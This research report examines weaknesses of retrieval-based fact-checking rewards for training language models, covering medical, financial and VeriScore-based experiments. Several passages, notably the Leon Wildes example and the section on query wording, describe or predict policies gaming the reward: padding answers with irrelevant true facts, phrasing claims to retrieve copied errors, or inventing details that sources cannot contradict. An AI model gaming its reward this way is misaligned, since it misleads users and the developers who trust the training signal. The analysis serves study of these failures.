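2. The retriever favours passages that resemble the query. This too is a matter of design. The study's ranking methods compare words or meaning, and none of them estimates whether a passage is accurate or settles the claim.
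3. Pages that repeat an error therefore rank high. This is an inference. Suppose a policy writes that a minor composer was born in 1847, when the correct year is 1874, and several websites have copied the same mistake. Those websites match every word of the query, while the correct pages match all but one. The study could not test this, because it never searched the open web and Wikipedia probably contains few copied errors.
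4. A larger collection contains more near matches. The results fit this closely. In the small collections, 39 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" had no passage on their subject, and the checker got only one of them wrong. The other 26 shared a collection with sentences about a related claim, and it got 15 wrong. Against all of Wikipedia it got 51 of the 65 wrong.
5. The verifier treats a near match as settling the claim. The evidence for this is incomplete. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" and three were technical failures, but the researchers did not check whether the passages justified those verdicts.

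Some of the 48 verdicts may be right, because the annotators may have missed a relevant sentence in Wikipedia. The study also does not report how many were "supported" and how many "refuted", and only "supported" verdicts would earn a reward. Still, a tendency to treat near matches as sufficient evidence would fit the results of Qiu and colleagues, whose verifiers often misjudged evidence that was on topic but incomplete.

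The researchers had used the 293 claims while developing their system, so they repeated the Wikipedia test on 714 new ones. The single-pass checker was right on only 13 of the 72 FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", but on 124 of the 144 with evidence. These figures all come from one small model, which answered "not enough information" least often of the ten when a claim had a definite label, so a more cautious verifier might be misled by near matches less often.

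More searching didn't solve the problem. On the new claims the agent scored 54.2% and the single-pass retriever 55.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, although the agent used almost nine model calls per claim and the single pass about one. The agent did better on claims labelled "not enough information" (24 of 72 on FEVER and 66 of 166 on FEVER 2.0, compared with 13 and 54 for the single pass) and worse on the rest. It also gave the verifier the complete evidence less often, which may explain its advantage on the "not enough information" claims.

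The example of the composer's birth year assumes that the search follows the mistaken wording, and there is some evidence that it does. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents by giving them a wrong hypothesis before they searched an artificial collection with balanced sets of documents for the wrong and right answers. The effect varied widely between agents, reducing accuracy by up to 43.5 points. One agent, Luna, more often got results in which most documents agreed with the hypothesis, and its queries repeated the hypothesis's wording. Because the ranking program matched those same words, the study could not determine whether Luna preferred documents that agreed with the hypothesis or retrieved them only because of its wording. This distinction hardly matters for a training reward, since the verifier would read slanted results either way.

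An earlier study, *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), found that slanted search results need not change the verdict. It used prompts to push a fact-checker based on Llama 3.1 towards one side. About half of the retrieved documents differed between the conditions, but the final verdicts shifted by only 0–4%. During training, however, a policy could learn to produce the few claims whose verdicts flip.

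The risk is probably greatest for small errors that nobody has corrected. A search for a famous myth also finds pages that debunk it, since they use the same words. In the composer's case, one page with the right year among VeriScore's ten results should be enough to make the verdict "inconclusive". The mistake therefore earns credit only if pages repeating the wrong year push the correct ones out of the results or the verifier misses the conflict.

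### Damaged evidence and poor sources

Even when the search finds the right page, the text may be incomplete or wrong. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured how much this matters. She gave two small models 190 claims, most of them false, in each of four languages, along with the fact-checking article written about each claim. Another model first removed the sentences that revealed the conclusion, and Shah then damaged the articles in several ways, at two levels of severity.

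Altering details in the sentences closest to the claim did the most harm. In English, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80% to 22% when Shah altered 40% of those sentences, and to 17% at the higher level of alteration. Deleting 40% of the closest sentences lowered it only to 56%. Replacing sentences with random ones did the least damage overall. In German, replacing 40% of the sentences lowered the same model's accuracy only from 71% to 67%. The models were much more accurate with irrelevant text than with relevant text that was wrong. A page with a copied error would also contain relevant text that was wrong.

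Language mattered nearly as much as the quality of the evidence. The table gives accuracy on the undamaged articles.

| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

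These percentages measure how often the models called claims refuted. Shah counted only that verdict as correct, and the datasets contained no true claims, so the results can't show how often a model would call a false claim supported. The percentages may also be inexact, because the paper states that only refuted claims count, yet they correspond to whole numbers out of all 190 claims. The differences are still too large to ignore. If a reward penalised contradicted claims and used a verifier like these, a policy could make false statements in Greek or Romanian with much less risk of a penalty than in English.

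Shah also had two stronger models grade the fact-checkers' explanations. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 17%, but its grade from DeepSeek R1 fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The graders were asked to assess how well the model used the evidence it had, without checking the claim independently, so a model that reasoned sensibly from an altered article could earn a fairly good grade for a wrong answer. A reward for staying faithful to retrieved sources has the same limitation.

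A verifier could be harder to mislead if it considered who published a page. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, tested this by asking 19 models, acting as research assistants, whether to include a document with false or misleading content in a summary for a user. Across 60 invented cases, the models included between 62% and 98% of the documents. A warning that the source was unreliable reduced this to between 0% and 50%, and for every model the warning was more effective than a fact-check of the content. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Chen and colleagues used as their verifier, included 93% of the documents when given neither, 20% with a fact-check and none with a source warning.

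These rates don't carry over directly to claim checkers, because deciding what to put in a summary is a different task from judging a claim. They do suggest that models can use information about a source when given it, but seldom work it out themselves. VeriScore's verifier gets no assessment of the websites behind its snippets. Restricting the search to a curated collection, as some medical checkers do, removes many bad pages but leaves more true claims without a source.

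Deliberately planted falsehoods can also do serious damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) found that when such falsehoods made up 3.1–7.4% of the evidence collection used to train a verifier, its F1 score fell by as much as 46.9% in relative terms in a single run.

### When the policy writes the query

In training, the policy's wording affects both the claim being judged and, through the search query, the evidence the verifier reads, whereas benchmark claims are written in advance by someone else. Ordinary training can teach the policy to exploit this. If two answers in a GRPO group make the same mistake, but only one phrases it in a way that retrieves websites repeating it, that answer scores higher and the algorithm reinforces its wording.

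Rewording a claim can considerably change the outcome of a fact-check even when the meaning stays the same. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which rewriting FEVER claims in conversational language reduced the share of relevant pages that a Wikipedia search found from 90% to 72.2%. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen et al., 2026) showed that deceptively worded claims can lower the accuracy of fact-checkers with web search from 78.7% to 53.7%. Both experiments made the checker's task harder on purpose. A policy in training doesn't have that aim, but its reward favours any phrasing that happens to produce a favourable verdict.

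The policy also chooses which subjects to write about, and the Ostrava results suggest that an unsettled claim is more likely to pass if the collection covers its subject well. If half of the 48 definite verdicts on unsettled claims were "supported", an unsettled claim would earn about 0.37 points on average in the full Wikipedia collection (24 of 65). In the small collections, a claim on a subject with no passages would have earned at most 0.03 (1 of 39). A policy could then gain by adding plausible details about well-documented subjects, where a search always returns something related. The one-half share is invented, and the real share could be much lower.

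Some designs reduce the policy's control over the search by having an extractor rewrite each claim in a standard form. This removes some of the policy's phrasing, but the extractor has to keep any mistaken fact. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains such an extractor with a reward that gives a weight of 0.40 to whether a reader could find correct and relevant evidence from the claim alone, and 0.30 to whether the claim names people, events and relations explicitly. This should help the retriever find the right subject, but a search for an explicit but wrong date can still return pages with the same wrong date.

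*Veri-R1* (2025) changes the verifier's training instead. Its verifier, trained by reinforcement learning, receives full credit for a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if it has found all the evidence that annotators marked, and half credit if it has found more than half. This discourages confident verdicts based on near matches, but it requires annotated evidence, which doesn't exist for the new claims that a policy writes during training. A simpler measure is to gather the documents for each question before training starts, as one reward that checks only for contradictions does, so that the policy's wording can't affect which pages are retrieved.

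No training experiment appears to have isolated the effect of query wording. The closest controlled study, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), trained a small model against seven verifiers with known flaws while an exact checker measured the true reward. None of the verifiers searched for evidence, so the policy had no query to influence. Chen and colleagues trained with live web search, but their evaluation searched the same web, so it could not isolate the effect either.

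Researchers could test whether a policy learns to phrase its claims for the search engine by training two copies of it with the same verifier. For one copy, the verifier would search with the policy's own claims. For the other, it would use queries written from the question alone. A reference verifier with independently collected evidence would then check both sets of answers. If the first copy earned a higher training reward without making more true claims, and the gap grew during training, this learned phrasing would be the likely cause.

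## Medical and financial claims that the sources do not cover

Even a well-phrased query cannot find evidence that is missing from the source collection. A policy that answers patients or investors makes claims about a drug at a specific dose or a company in a specific quarter. The collection may contain only general statements, an outdated figure, or two conflicting sources on these subjects.

### Checking long medical answers

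*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete claim checker's verdicts on medical answers with those of clinicians. Its main dataset, MedExpert, has 540 questions about mental health and pregnancy, each with a long answer in which clinicians had highlighted false statements. The original annotators had often disagreed, so five clinicians re-examined the 225 sentences with a highlighted error. They confirmed the error in only 86, found no error in 63, and recorded only an omission or a general comment in the other 76.

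The checker split these 225 sentences into claims, about three per sentence, and retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection called MEDIC. MEDIC holds 30.3 million passages from PubMed (an index of biomedical research), the clinical reference work StatPearls, and medical textbooks. The researchers left out Wikipedia, partly to avoid dialogue from medical television dramas. The verifier could give the usual three verdicts, here named supported, refuted and no evidence, or a fourth, ambiguous, if the passages conflicted.

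The researchers compared four retrievers. MedCPT was trained on medical searches. RRF-2 merges MedCPT's ranking with one based on shared words, and RRF-4 adds rankings from a model for scientific text and a general model. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large general-purpose model, performed best. The researchers used six language models in turn as the verifier.

The table shows results for the Qwen3 retriever with GPT-5.4 as the verifier. The counts follow from the precision and recall in the paper. A sentence is flagged if any of its claims received a verdict listed on the left.

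| Verdicts that count against a sentence | False sentences flagged (of 86) | Correct sentences flagged (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 22 | 17 |
| Contradicted or not addressed | 36 | 41 |
| Contradicted, not addressed or ambiguous | 48 | 54 |

A reward that credits a sentence only if the verifier marks all its claims as supported would have credited 38 of the 86 false sentences and not credited 54 of the 139 correct ones. A reward that penalises only contradictions would have left 64 of the false sentences unpenalised and penalised 17 of the correct ones.

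The correct sentences here are harder than usual to verify, because a clinician had once objected to each of them. But the problem also appears in the full dataset, where the reported scores imply that about a third of the 9,950 sentences that clinicians had accepted contained at least one claim the verifier did not support. The count of false sentences may make the verifier look more accurate than it is, because the five clinicians could see the votes and reasoning of six verifiers when they made their decisions.

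To compare these results with results on easier material, Huang and colleagues replaced the small evidence collections of four existing medical claim sets with MEDIC. SciFact and SciFact-Open contain claims drawn from research articles, HealthVer contains health claims from search results, and CovidFact contains claims about COVID-19. The researchers also measured how many documents in each original collection have a matching title in MEDIC.

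| Dataset | Original evidence found in MEDIC | False claims labelled contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% |
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% |
| MedExpert, re-examined sentences | unknown | 26% |

The checker caught fewer false claims where MEDIC contained less of the evidence. The datasets also differ in other ways, so coverage may not be the only cause. Nobody can calculate coverage for MedExpert, because an invented claim may have no matching evidence in any collection.

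Good evidence can fail to match the wording of a claim. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the retriever might find only a dose of 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The verifier then has to assume a weight and convert the dose, and 400 mg falls within the range for anyone from 40 to 80 kg. In another example, the claim is that elderly patients need a lower dose, which may follow only from combining a passage on ageing and the liver with one on the liver and dosage.

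### Stronger models and wider search

Replacing the MedCPT retriever with the better Qwen3 cut the share of claims that GPT-5.4 labelled "no evidence" from 26% to 8%. The share labelled "supported" rose from 65% to 78%, while the share labelled "refuted" rose only from 5% to 7%. The number of false sentences labelled contradicted rose only from 17 to 22, which could be chance. A better retriever would therefore mainly increase the reward the policy receives. Some of that increase is surely deserved, but the study gives no estimate of how much.

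The choice of verifier mattered more, though the ranking followed no obvious pattern. Mistral Small 3, a small and relatively old model, caught 30 of the 86 false sentences, while GPT-5.4 caught 22 and Gemma 3 caught 7. MedGemma, a version of Gemma fine-tuned for medicine, caught 14. GPT-5.4 still caught 22 when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens.

The researchers also replaced MEDIC with live search, using Google filtered for authoritative domains such as .edu and .gov, then Google Scholar, then both together. The checker caught 15, 13 and 13 false sentences respectively, compared with 22 using MEDIC. The four sources differed significantly overall (p = 0.036), but no pair did after correction for multiple comparisons. Live search did not improve detection and may have worsened it.

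For example, an answer about pregnancy stated that dizziness upon standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. The clinician marked this claim as false because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. In MEDIC, the retriever found passages that define the condition as a sustained drop in blood pressure of at least 20 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic within three minutes of standing up, and that describe it as sometimes having no symptoms. GPT-5.4 correctly concluded that dizziness is a possible symptom of the condition, not another name for it, and labelled the claim refuted.

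Google returned nine results, most of which also described a fall in blood pressure. But one, from UCLA Health, put the name of the condition in brackets after the words "Feeling dizzy when standing up". GPT-5.4 quoted that phrase and labelled the claim supported. Pages for patients often simplify in this way, even on respected hospitals' sites, so a filter for trustworthy domains doesn't remove them. A policy rewarded by a verifier that relies on such a search could learn to repeat the simplification.

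### What goes wrong in the medical checks

Huang and colleagues sorted the failures into two lists, one for retrieved passages and one for the verifier's reasoning. They began with categories suggested by their work with clinicians, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed additions over six rounds. The model then labeled 200 passages from each retriever and 281 explanations from each verifier. The percentages below can total more than 100 because a passage can have several problems.

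| Problem with a retrieved passage | Qwen3 retriever | Range across the four retrievers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | 14% | 14–35% |
| Related subject only, such as the same class of drugs | 29.5% | 28.5–32% |
| Broader or narrower group of patients or treatment than in the claim | 56% | 56–71.5% |
| Weak source, such as a very small study, an animal study or an opinion piece | 46.5% | 28–62% |
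| On the subject, but neither affirms nor contradicts the claim | 41% | 41–55% |
| Text cut off or badly divided | 4.5% | 0–9% |

Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retriever, or one to two of the ten that a verifier reads, had none of these problems. For MedCPT the figure was 2%. The share of weak sources is high for a collection made up of PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks, but PubMed includes case reports and tiny trials as well as large ones. The list has no category for outdated evidence because MEDIC doesn't record publication dates. Without those dates, a verifier cannot determine whether a newer guideline has replaced an old one.

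| Problem with the verifier's reasoning | GPT-5.4 | Range across the six verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out relevant passages | 3.2% | 3.2–20.6% |
| Relies on passages that are off the subject | 0.4% | 0.4–6.0% |
| Misreads a passage | 1.4% | 1.4–16.0% |
| Concludes more than the passages allow | 6.4% | 6.4–22.1% |
| Leaves a conflict between passages unresolved | 2.5% | 2.5–10.3% |
| Lacks basic clinical reasoning | 1.8% | 1.8–3.2% |
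| Sounds more certain than the evidence warrants | 2.8% | 2.8–15.3% |
| Sounds less certain than the evidence warrants | 2.5% | 1.1–6.0% |
| Gives a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning | 0.4% | 0–1.8% |
| Adds information that is not in the passages | 0% | 0–2.8% |

By this measure GPT-5.4 reasoned correctly on 89% of the claims, although it missed most of the false sentences. Both results can hold because "correct" here means faithful to the passages, and a faithful verifier cannot catch an error if the passages don't settle the claim. Alternatively, Claude, as the judge, may have overlooked the same mistakes as GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3 caught the most false sentences but reasoned correctly on only 64% of the claims, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of its success to luck.

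The passage labels are more reliable than the reasoning labels. In spot checks, Claude's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.86 for passages and 0.57 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was as low as 0.26 on whether a verifier had used the right passages.

### Company accounts and statistical tables

Financial claims are harder to check than they look, because a number is only correct for a particular company, measure, period and unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) gives Apple's income statement as an example. Total operating expenses were $57.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and $62.2 billion in 2025. A claim that gives the 2024 total for 2025 would match a number in the correct row of the table, but one column away from the right answer.

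Hall and colleagues wrote 600 questions about the annual reports of 28 American companies and removed the totals, so that a model had to calculate them. For Apple, that meant adding research costs of $34,550 million to selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million. Of the Qwen3-30B answers that a language-model judge accepted, 166 were correct and 87, about a third, were wrong. In another comparison, four methods checked the same 92 wrong answers. The strictest accepted 6 and the most lenient accepted all 92.

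VeriFin accepted 304 of Qwen3-30B's correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It uses a language model to plan the check, but takes the figures from the machine-readable data that companies file with their reports. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, and a solver then compares the result with the answer. If it cannot find a figure or a formula, it abstains. The test suited the method because the researchers built the questions from the same machine-readable data. VeriFin would have to abstain on a policy's claims about a company's strategy or its standing among competitors, because those claims would have no formula.

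*FormaFin* (2026) applies a similar idea to debt covenants, the clauses in loan contracts that restrict a borrower. A small model turns each clause into a formula, and FormaFin flags any answer that differs from the formula's result. It caught 98.0–99.7% of the errors made by several open models and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. One of these models answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, but 99.0% of its answers that FormaFin accepted were correct.

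A financial figure can become outdated within three months. If the source collection ended with Apple's 2024 report, a verifier would compare a correct claim about 2025 with the 2024 total and might judge it contradicted. Training would then push the policy towards the old figure, which is worse than giving it no signal. Dates are a common source of error even with current documents. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, describe a model that dated earnings per share of 70.86 yuan to 15 May 2025, when the document gave them as of 31 March. After they trained models to avoid such errors, 55% of the remaining errors were missing dates and 28% were wrong dates, often from confusing financial years with calendar years.

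Companies sometimes restate published figures to correct or reclassify them, so two official documents can give different numbers for the same year. A verifier might accept either number or find the evidence ambiguous. Neither of the two benchmarks built on company filings measures this. VeriFin searches only one filing at a time, and *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) excludes companies whose data had inconsistencies caused by restatements.

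Filings often state amounts in thousands or millions, so a claim in the wrong unit can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. VeriFin converts the units first and then allows a difference of half the last digit in the filing, which is $0.5 million for figures in whole millions. Under that rule, "about $62 billion" would fail as a statement of Apple's expenses because it is $151 million too low. A reward this strict would teach a policy to copy exact figures, while a looser one would let through small errors, which are hard for language models to spot. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 caught every altered statement when the alterations left odd decimals, such as $534.66 million among whole numbers, but 79% when Panda rounded the altered figures as a real company would.

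**Numbers that must be calculated.** Many statistical claims can't be checked against a single table cell. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) generated 78,503 claims from 434 tables of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes economic statistics. A typical claim is that a country moved from one rank to another between two years, or recorded its highest value in a decade. Checking it requires finding the right table, selecting the right rows and comparing them. The tables average almost 600,000 rows, far too many for a model to read, so the researchers' system writes database queries. It often failed to find the right table or data, and so returned many verdicts of "not enough information". A model asked to guess the missing figures from memory was exactly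 right only 2% of the time.

Yin and colleagues give the example of checking whether a company's profit met expectations. The answer depends on analysts' forecasts, many of which are available only to subscribers. An open search may find a news report that quotes one forecast, or nothing. VeriFin, FinVerBench and the OECD benchmark all rely on public data, so they cannot show how often the lack of paid data matters.

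### When visible figures do not add up

Missing information can also make a verifier too strict. Panda gave fourteen models simplified accounts from 43 large American companies and asked whether the figures were consistent. The test had 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with one altered figure. The models received a checklist of relationships to verify, such as whether the parts of a total add up.

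| Checker | Altered accounts caught | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with fixed rules | 52% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43 clean accounts, and its arithmetic was right in 39 of those cases. For example, it added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the stated total of current assets was $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts had left out the other current assets. The fixed-rule program had the same problem. With 15 rules it raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the errors in the full benchmark, and with 30 rules it caught every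 error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

The checklist may have encouraged these mistakes because it listed relationships without saying that some items might be missing. Panda also used only one prompt for the main comparison. The failure rates therefore probably exaggerate how strict these models are in general. Since GRPO only compares answers within a group, the policy would learn nothing from a group in which the verifier rejected every answer.

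### What a gap in coverage does to the reward

A simplified calculation shows how missing sources affect training. Suppose the sources cover all general textbook statements and a share *c* of the specialist claims a policy might write. The verifier judges every covered claim correctly and labels the rest "not addressed". The table gives the average credit for each kind of claim under two rules.

| Kind of claim | Credit only if supported | Credit unless contradicted |
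|---|---|---|
| True specialist claim | *c* | 1 |
| False specialist claim | 0 | 1 − *c* |
| True textbook statement | 1 | 1 |

If *c* is 0.4, a true specialist claim gets a reward of 0.4 under the stricter rule, while a textbook statement gets 1. A policy can therefore raise its reward by replacing "reduce the dose in the third trimester" with "talk to your doctor about your dose". Under the lenient rule, a true specialist claim gets full credit, but a false one still gets 0.6, so the penalty for inventing details is fairly small.

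Both rules give a true specialist claim an advantage of exactly *c* over a false one. The choice of rule determines whether true claims lose credit or false ones gain it, but it gives the verifier no more information to separate them. Real verifiers also make mistakes, but the MedExpert counts look similar. Correct sentences passed more often than false ones by 17 percentage points under the strict rule and 13 under the lenient one. Missing evidence and verifier mistakes both contribute to this weak training signal.

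A third option is to leave uncovered claims out of the score. Invented detail would then not affect the score, but it could still raise the total reward if another part of the reward favours long or detailed answers.

Some medical rewards accept claims that the sources do not cover. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models with GRPO to explain medical reports to patients. Its source collection holds about 54,000 entries from drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The verifier counts a claim as supported if the retrieved evidence supports it or doesn't contradict it. If there is no explicit evidence, the claim still passes if it reflects established medical consensus, which the verifier has to judge from what it learned in training. This rule avoids penalizing true common knowledge that the collection omits, but it could also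 let a plausible invention pass. The reward includes a target number of valid claims, as in VeriScore, so an accepted invention would count toward that target.

Xie and colleagues report that the share of supported claims rose from 93.5% to 96.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and that clinicians preferred its answers in a blind comparison on 250 cases. These results make widespread invention unlikely, although the study doesn't measure invented detail separately. If the evaluation used the same lenient definition of "supported" as the reward, it would also have counted invented claims that the sources don't cover as supported.

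One of their comparisons comes close to testing a verifier with no sources. When they removed retrieval from the factuality reward, presumably leaving the verifier to rely on memory, 94.3% of claims were supported, compared with 95.4% when they trained with no factuality reward. A verifier without sources may thus have been worse for accuracy than no verifier, as one would expect if it let unsupported claims through. But the difference is only about one percentage point, and the paper does not show which claims caused it.

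Other projects use a strict rule. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), every claim in the model's summary must cite a retrieved passage that supports it, and the model loses its reward for a correct answer if this check fails. This rule should discourage made-up claims, but it also gives the model a reason to avoid true claims it has found no source for.

Yin and colleagues found a related loss of detail in their financial training run. Their reward falls as the number of incorrect claims rises, so an answer with no claims gets the highest factuality score. They added a second reward for answers with at least as many claims as the original model's. Without it, the average number of claims on a public test set fell from 13.4 to 12.0 for one model and from 11.4 to 10.3 for another, but on the company's own test set it did not fall below the starting level. The verifier checked claims against documents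 supplied with the question, so the drop reflects general caution more than missing sources. Yin and colleagues did not examine whether the lost claims were the more specialised ones.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding training questions for which the search finds fewer than three reliable documents. This makes the rewards more dependable, but the policy gets no factual training on the subjects where sources are scarcest, so its behaviour there depends on what it learned elsewhere.

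None of these four training projects measured whether a policy moved from specialist claims to generalities, or whether it learned to invent details that its sources could not contradict. The tests of medical and financial checkers make both effects plausible, but both are still predictions.

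## True statements that do not answer the question: training on VeriScore

While developing Meta's training recipe, Chen and colleagues saw their policy pad its answers with true, supported claims that did not help answer the question. Their paper, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, reports how this padding changed as they changed the reward.

In an early experiment, a model trained on VeriScore answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It offered more information on immigration law, then gave a long list of correct facts about it. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but it contained only one fact about Wildes.

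The verifier was right to mark the statements about immigration law as "supported", since they were true and could be checked. The fault lay in the reward, which counted supported claims whatever they were about. VeriScore does this because Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and a claim can meet that definition without bearing on the question. The older checker SAFE had a language model judge whether each claim was relevant, but Song and colleagues left this step out because it was slow and expensive and sometimes removed claims that were worth checking. That was a reasonable choice for comparing finished models, since nobody had trained those models to raise their scores with off-topic facts.

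Chen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. This model would be useless, but it would score very well on both precision and detail.

### The model, the checker and the reward

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Another Meta model, Llama 4, wrote 7,000 training questions in the style of real chatbot conversations, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Training had two stages:

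1. For each of 3,000 questions, the model wrote ten answers, and the original VeriScore picked the one with the highest factual precision. The model then learned to imitate the chosen answers. This stage also taught it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. On the other 4,000 questions, the model trained with GRPO, writing four answers to each. It went through the questions once.

In the second stage, the faster version of VeriScore scored the answers using Llama-3.3-70B and Google Search. It ran on 32 high-end graphics processors, compared with 40 for generating the answers and training the policy. The policy had no search engine, so it could improve its precision only by recalling facts more carefully or being more cautious about what it wrote.

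The reward for an answer was

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0).

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any of this training. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format received a reward of −1 regardless of its content.

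The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. As a result, an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5 instead of 1, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95. The term therefore favours longer answers at equal precision even when λ is zero, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent attempt to reproduce this method and four others.

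The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. For this term, the base model wrote its own answer to the question and then judged which of the two answers was better. It was instructed to consider overall quality and how well each answer followed the user's request, and not to check any facts. The model that judged precision did not consider relevance.

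### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained the policy with several versions of the reward to see what its terms contributed. They measured precision with the original VeriScore. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the base model's, so 50% means GPT-4o found them equally good. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
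|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on the precision term alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers more closely and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

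The claim counts fit that explanation. Compared with the model trained on precision alone, the model trained on precision and detail wrote 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was correct. When the reward also included relevance, the detail term added 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, so about two thirds of the net addition was correct, close to the model's overall precision. A policy that is free to write about anything can add claims it is unlikely to get wrong, while further details on the actual subject seem to have been about as likely to be wrong as the rest of the answer. However, these are differences between the averages of separately trained models, and the study did not label individual claims as relevant or irrelevant.

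The number of supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 with the detail term, which is puzzling because the bonus is so small. With λ = 0.01 and a natural logarithm, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds only 0.007 to the reward through the detail term. If the answer also has 10 unsupported claims, the same change adds 0.139 through the precision term. The table has no margins of error, so some of the increase may be chance variation between training runs. The overall pattern is better supported, since the win rate fell to 45.7% when Chen and colleagues raised λ to 0.1, even with the relevance term in place.

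The headline results come from their main model, which uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 and so has no detail term. They also consider λ = 0.01 with μ = 0.1 a reasonable choice for anyone who wants more detail and accepts some additional related information.

In the ablation, the model trained on precision alone wrote more supported claims than the base model, 30.0 against 23.5. The ablation therefore doesn't show the much shorter answers that Chen and colleagues had reported from training on factuality alone. The model did lose detail after the supervised stage, in which it imitated the most precise of its ten answers, and wrote only 17.5 supported claims per answer. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped to reverse this during GRPO, since it lowers the reward most for very short answers.

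Answer quality also suffered when Chen and colleagues trained a comparison model with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs by factual precision and kept the two answers within about 10% of each other in length, so that the model could not simply learn to write less. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was 37.8%. Although they don't report what was wrong with its answers, the result suggests that rewarding precision alone can lower answer quality whichever training algorithm is used.

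### Hard questions

The main model's results varied across the six test sets. The most revealing set is FACTORY, which has human-checked questions on which even leading models reach only about 40% precision, according to the paper. On the hard portion of this set, training raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims per answer from 7.8 to 20.2, the largest improvement on any of the six sets. But it was also the only set on which the win rate stayed below half, at 47.1%.

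Some of this improvement is surely real. The training encouraged the model to reason about which details it was sure of and to leave out the others. In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model named a founder, gave an exact founding date and claimed over 170,000 emergency visits a year. Chen and colleagues mark these claims as errors. The trained model left them out and added other facts, such as the hospital's street address.

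The number of supported claims on FACTORY more than doubled, and leaving out doubtful claims can't explain that increase. The training questions covered other subjects, so the policy probably learned few new facts about the ones in FACTORY. It may have stated more of the facts it had already learned, or it may have added general statements to the few it had, as in the answer about Wildes. The below-average win rate is some evidence for the second explanation, but deciding between them would require counting the irrelevant claims.

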